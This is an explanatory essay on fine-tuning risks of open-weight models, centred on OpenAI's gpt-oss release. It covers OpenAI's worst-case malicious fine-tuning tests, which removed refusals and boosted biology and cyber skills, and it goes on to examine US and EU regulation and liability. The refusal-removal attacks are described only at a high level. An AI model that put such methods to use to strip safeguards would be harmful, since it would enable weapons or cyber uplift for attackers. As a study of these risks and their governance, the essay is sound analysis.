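In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and encouraged people to fine-tune them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) calls them "entirely customizable", and its product page offers full-parameter fine-tuning. The licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone modify and redistribute the models, including commercially. According to OpenAI's help page, a usage policy also applies, but it can't stop anyone from training a model they have downloaded.

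OpenAI assumed that other people would retrain the models it published, so before release it tested how dangerous retraining could make them. Other companies also publish models that can be retrained. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2 by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

### Filtered data and ordinary refusals

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two safeguards built into the weights. OpenAI removed some harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, reusing a filter from GPT-4o. It then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests. OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass these refusals, and that it could not respond by adding protections or revoking access.

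Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that did not have these cuts. With refusals trained out of both models, gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving the data therefore seems to have removed little biology knowledge, whether legitimate or hazardous.

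Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not quickly gain much by training the model on more biology text. This is weak evidence about weapons knowledge, because the filter removed particular documents, while the cuts only reduced the amount of biology. They acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents might make the model more capable. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison lacks the control group that O'Brien and colleagues had in *Deep Ignorance*.

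### Simulating a well-funded attacker

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as capable as possible in biology and cyber offence. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model further but not build a similar one from scratch. Most tests of fine-tuning resistance assume an attacker with far less money.

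OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which comes to about $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. This attacker's computing budget is also in the millions, so the budget alone doesn't explain why the attacker couldn't train a model from scratch. The attacker must mostly lack expertise, data and money for the experiments that come before a successful run.

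One version of the model was trained not to refuse requests. It then refused almost no unsafe requests and could still answer difficult science questions. Another version was trained further on biology and on using a web browser. The table compares this second version with human experts, whose scores are given as percentages.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers about creating biological threats | 20 | Above |
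| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 40 (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (most common expert answer) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory procedures | 42 (median), 54 (higher baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4 (80th percentile) | Below |

The fine-tuned model matched or beat many experts at answering questions but was worse at finding out why a laboratory procedure had failed. OpenAI's internal threshold for "High" biological capability is meaningful help that lets a novice create a known biological threat. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model fell short of this. The model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model already judged to be under the threshold, on every internal biology test but one, where it led by a point.

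Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser, so a defence that only stopped the model from relearning hazardous biology would have prevented little of it. Making refusals survive fine-tuning would have helped more, but the defences tested so far have mostly failed to do this.

For cyber offence, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and tested it on professional-level ones. Any improvement was within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, completed a task without hints. The released version had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

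Fine-tuning resistance limited to cyber offence would have made little difference here, because the released model was already about as capable as the fine-tuned version. A later model that overcame those general failures could be dangerous without anyone fine-tuning it on hacking. This fits the earlier evidence that offensive skill depends heavily on ordinary programming ability.

### Small steps and unpublished thresholds

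Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also tested how much gpt-oss-120b would add to what open models could already do. In biology, the fine-tuned version was generally the best of the open models tested, but usually by a small margin. They did not fine-tune the competing models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, so they probably underestimated those models' abilities and overestimated what gpt-oss added. This makes their conclusion that the added risk is small more credible.

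A rule based only on added risk would permit any number of small increases in risk. If each new open model scored three points above the previous best on a test of hazardous capability, no single release would look like a large change, but ten would add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

OpenAI had three outside reviewers check the method, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. One reviewer, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 of the 22 and considered six of them urgent. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It was not asked about better-funded actors, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and then published the result.

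METR's main remaining concern is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not say what they were. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Outsiders can see the models' scores, but they can't check how much a model would have to improve on ProtocolQA before OpenAI classified it as High.

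Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI do not expect this approach to work indefinitely. They say that if progress continues, even small open models may reach the High level, and safe release will then probably require new methods. One example they give is preventing users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, for which they cite Henderson and colleagues' task blocking, TAR and Booster. OpenAI did not use such topic-specific resistance for this release.

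### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines "critical harms" to include mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The definition excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

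The California Legislature's *SB 1047* covered modification after release in unusual detail. Developers would have had to explain how their tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which included both fine-tuning and removing safeguards. They would also have had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that prevented the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm. The strictest provision would have prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

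Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. If the fine-tuning used less computation, the original developer was meant to remain responsible for the derivative. But the clause on fine-tuned derivatives repeats the $10 million minimum, so read literally, it excludes cheap fine-tuning, such as the $200 job that removed Llama 2-Chat's safety training. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the duty to test for modifications has no minimum cost.

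SB 1047 did not explicitly require fine-tuning resistance. But a developer who relied on refusals would have had trouble showing reasonable care, because people can remove them cheaply. If no available defence reduced the risk enough, the bill's ban on unreasonable risk would have required the developer to keep the weights private.

The bill would not have covered gpt-oss-120b, based on the model's reported training run. A covered model had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The reported run took 2.1 million processor-hours, which would cost that much only at about $48 an hour, far above normal prices.

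Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 because of this reliance on size. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues studied support this concern, since they were tiny by the bill's standards but could be adapted to viruses for under $80. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. His message does not discuss open weights or derivatives, so it isn't a judgement on that part of the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk had cautiously supported it.

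California enacted a different frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. It mainly requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It does not set a standard for fine-tuning resistance.

### The European Union's rules on modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, three days before the gpt-oss release, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

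The EU AI Act's strictest duties for AI models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate smaller models whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. Providers must test such models adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Releasing the model as open source does not exempt them.

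The gpt-oss-120b training run probably falls below this threshold too. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training, so the run's 2.1 million H100-hours would come to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed. Real training runs are slower, which lowers the total, but lower-precision arithmetic or other computation that counts towards the threshold could raise it.

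Someone who fine-tunes a model can become its provider under the Act. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is additional training that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The new provider has to document only the modification, but if the original model had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the stricter duties for such models.

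Harmful fine-tuning can fall far below this limit. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.2% as many processor-hours as the original training, so it would need to be roughly 150 times larger to reach a third. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify. For nearly all fine-tuned models, therefore, only the original provider has duties under these rules, however much the fine-tuning has changed what the model will do.

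The Commission justifies the limit partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. It doesn't say that providers should foresee the effects of small modifications. But providers can easily foresee that refusals can be removed cheaply, because researchers have demonstrated it on many models and OpenAI warns about it in its model card.

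The guidelines also make it harder to restrict fine-tuning through a licence. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties, but only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute them freely. A model whose licence prohibited fine-tuning on weapons biology would therefore lose the exemption. A technical lock is a less clear case, because it leaves users the legal right to modify the model but makes that right nearly useless.

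### The code of practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. The risks that signatories must assess include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, and xAI has signed only this chapter.

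The chapter comes closer than the other rules described here to requiring fine-tuning resistance. It calls for safety mitigations that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. It doesn't specify how many training steps a safeguard must survive or how much general capability a developer may give up for it. The mitigations it suggests are familiar. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, mentions training the model to refuse harmful requests and widening access in stages, starting with registered users of the provider's own service.

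The chapter also says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a reliable form of topic-specific resistance appeared, signatories could be pressed to adopt it even if the law did not change. For now, regulators can demand little under this principle, because no defence has made a model lastingly resistant while keeping it fully useful.

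### Three possible rules

A legislature could go further by requiring models to resist fine-tuning in named hazard domains, requiring worst-case testing before release, or banning open release of models above a set level of capability. These rules would burden different people and depend on different evidence.

| Rule | Who bears the cost | Proof a regulator could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance in named domains | Developers, people who work close to the hazard and, if the defence is a lock, everyone who fine-tunes | Results of outside attacks up to a stated budget, with separate scores for general capability, neighbouring knowledge and trainability |
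| Worst-case testing | Mainly developers | Scores of maliciously fine-tuned versions, compared with thresholds fixed in advance |
| No open release above a capability level | Developers of the most capable open models and everyone who needs their weights | Capability scores before and after fine-tuning |

The best argument for requiring resistance is that nothing outside the weights protects a model after release. A requirement would also give developers a reason to invest in defences they currently gain nothing from. But nobody knows how to meet a strict standard, so imposing one would in practice ban open release. A lenient standard would reward defences that, like TAR, pass a narrow test but leave the model barely usable. A regulator would therefore have to test usefulness as carefully as resistance, and choose for itself which attacks to use in the resistance tests.

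Smaller companies that build on somebody else's model could not filter its pretraining data, so a rule covering them would have to allow another kind of defence.

When a model passes worst-case testing, legitimate users lose nothing, because the developer can publish it fully trainable. The testing also measures the outcome that matters, what an attacker could do with the model. The gpt-oss release shows that a large developer can run such tests and let outsiders examine them. METR suggests that developers publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model, or at least show any changes to the public or to outside reviewers before using them. A regulator could require either practice.

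The main objection to a testing rule is that the tests take place once, while the release is permanent. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated the worst case, including small training datasets and simple tools. An attacker two years later may have better data, better tools and cheaper computing. Testing at this level could also cost more than a university group or small company can afford. Exempting small models would help these developers, but Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous would then apply. A testing rule also needs a consequence for failure, and the obvious one is to make the developer keep the weights private until it has reduced the risk.

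Prohibiting open release above a capability level avoids relying on an unproven defence. Released weights can't be recalled, so it may be better to wait until someone has shown that a safeguard works. Companies could still sell access to the model and offer fine-tuning through their own service, with the limits described in the previous section.

This rule would also do little if equally capable models were available from other countries. Two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. They were good enough at biology to change OpenAI's assessment of how much its own release would add to what was already available. A ban in the United States or Europe would not have stopped either Chinese release. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended monitoring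 the risks of open weights and preparing to act, but did not recommend restricting the weights at that time.

### Liability and reasonable care

A legislature could also leave the choice of safeguard to developers and make them pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. California's negligence law already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 starts from that law. Supporters of developer liability argue that a company creates a foreseeable risk when it publishes a model knowing that people can cheaply remove its safeguards, and that it should take the precautions a careful company would.

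One common account of reasonable care, from the American judge Learned Hand, compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it can be expected to prevent. The precaution is required if

B < Δp × L,

where B is the burden, Δp is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose that a defence lowers the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one in a thousand. The expected saving is $500,000. If the defence costs $100,000 and does not affect users, reasonable care requires it. If it is a lock that costs 1,000 companies $10,000 each in lost fine-tuning, the burden is $10 million and reasonable care does not require it, provided the court counts users' losses. For a pandemic that would cause $100 billion of damage, the same reduction in probability would be worth $100 million and would justify the lock. These figures are invented, but they show that what counts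 as reasonable depends on how much usefulness the defence costs, as well as on how much protection it gives.

Such a standard could adapt to new evidence without new legislation. A defence that an attacker can undo in a few minutes has a small Δp, so a developer would not have to give up much usefulness for it. Δp would also be lower if similar unprotected models were available. If someone found a durable defence with few side effects, leaving it out could become negligent.

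The strongest objection is that the developer of an open-weight model can't see who has downloaded it or stop a criminal from retraining it, and the criminal is the one who chooses to cause the harm. SB 1047 partly allowed for this, since its shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer controlled. But its duty of reasonable care also applied to derivatives in general. Courts would have to decide how far a developer's responsibility extends when several strangers may each have changed the model a little.

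Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. A small developer could never pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit might barely influence its decision to release a model. A large company has more to lose and might withhold a useful model over a risk that no court would have called unreasonable. Compulsory insurance could reduce the first problem, but insurers would need an estimate of Δp for each defence, which the published tests do not yet provide.
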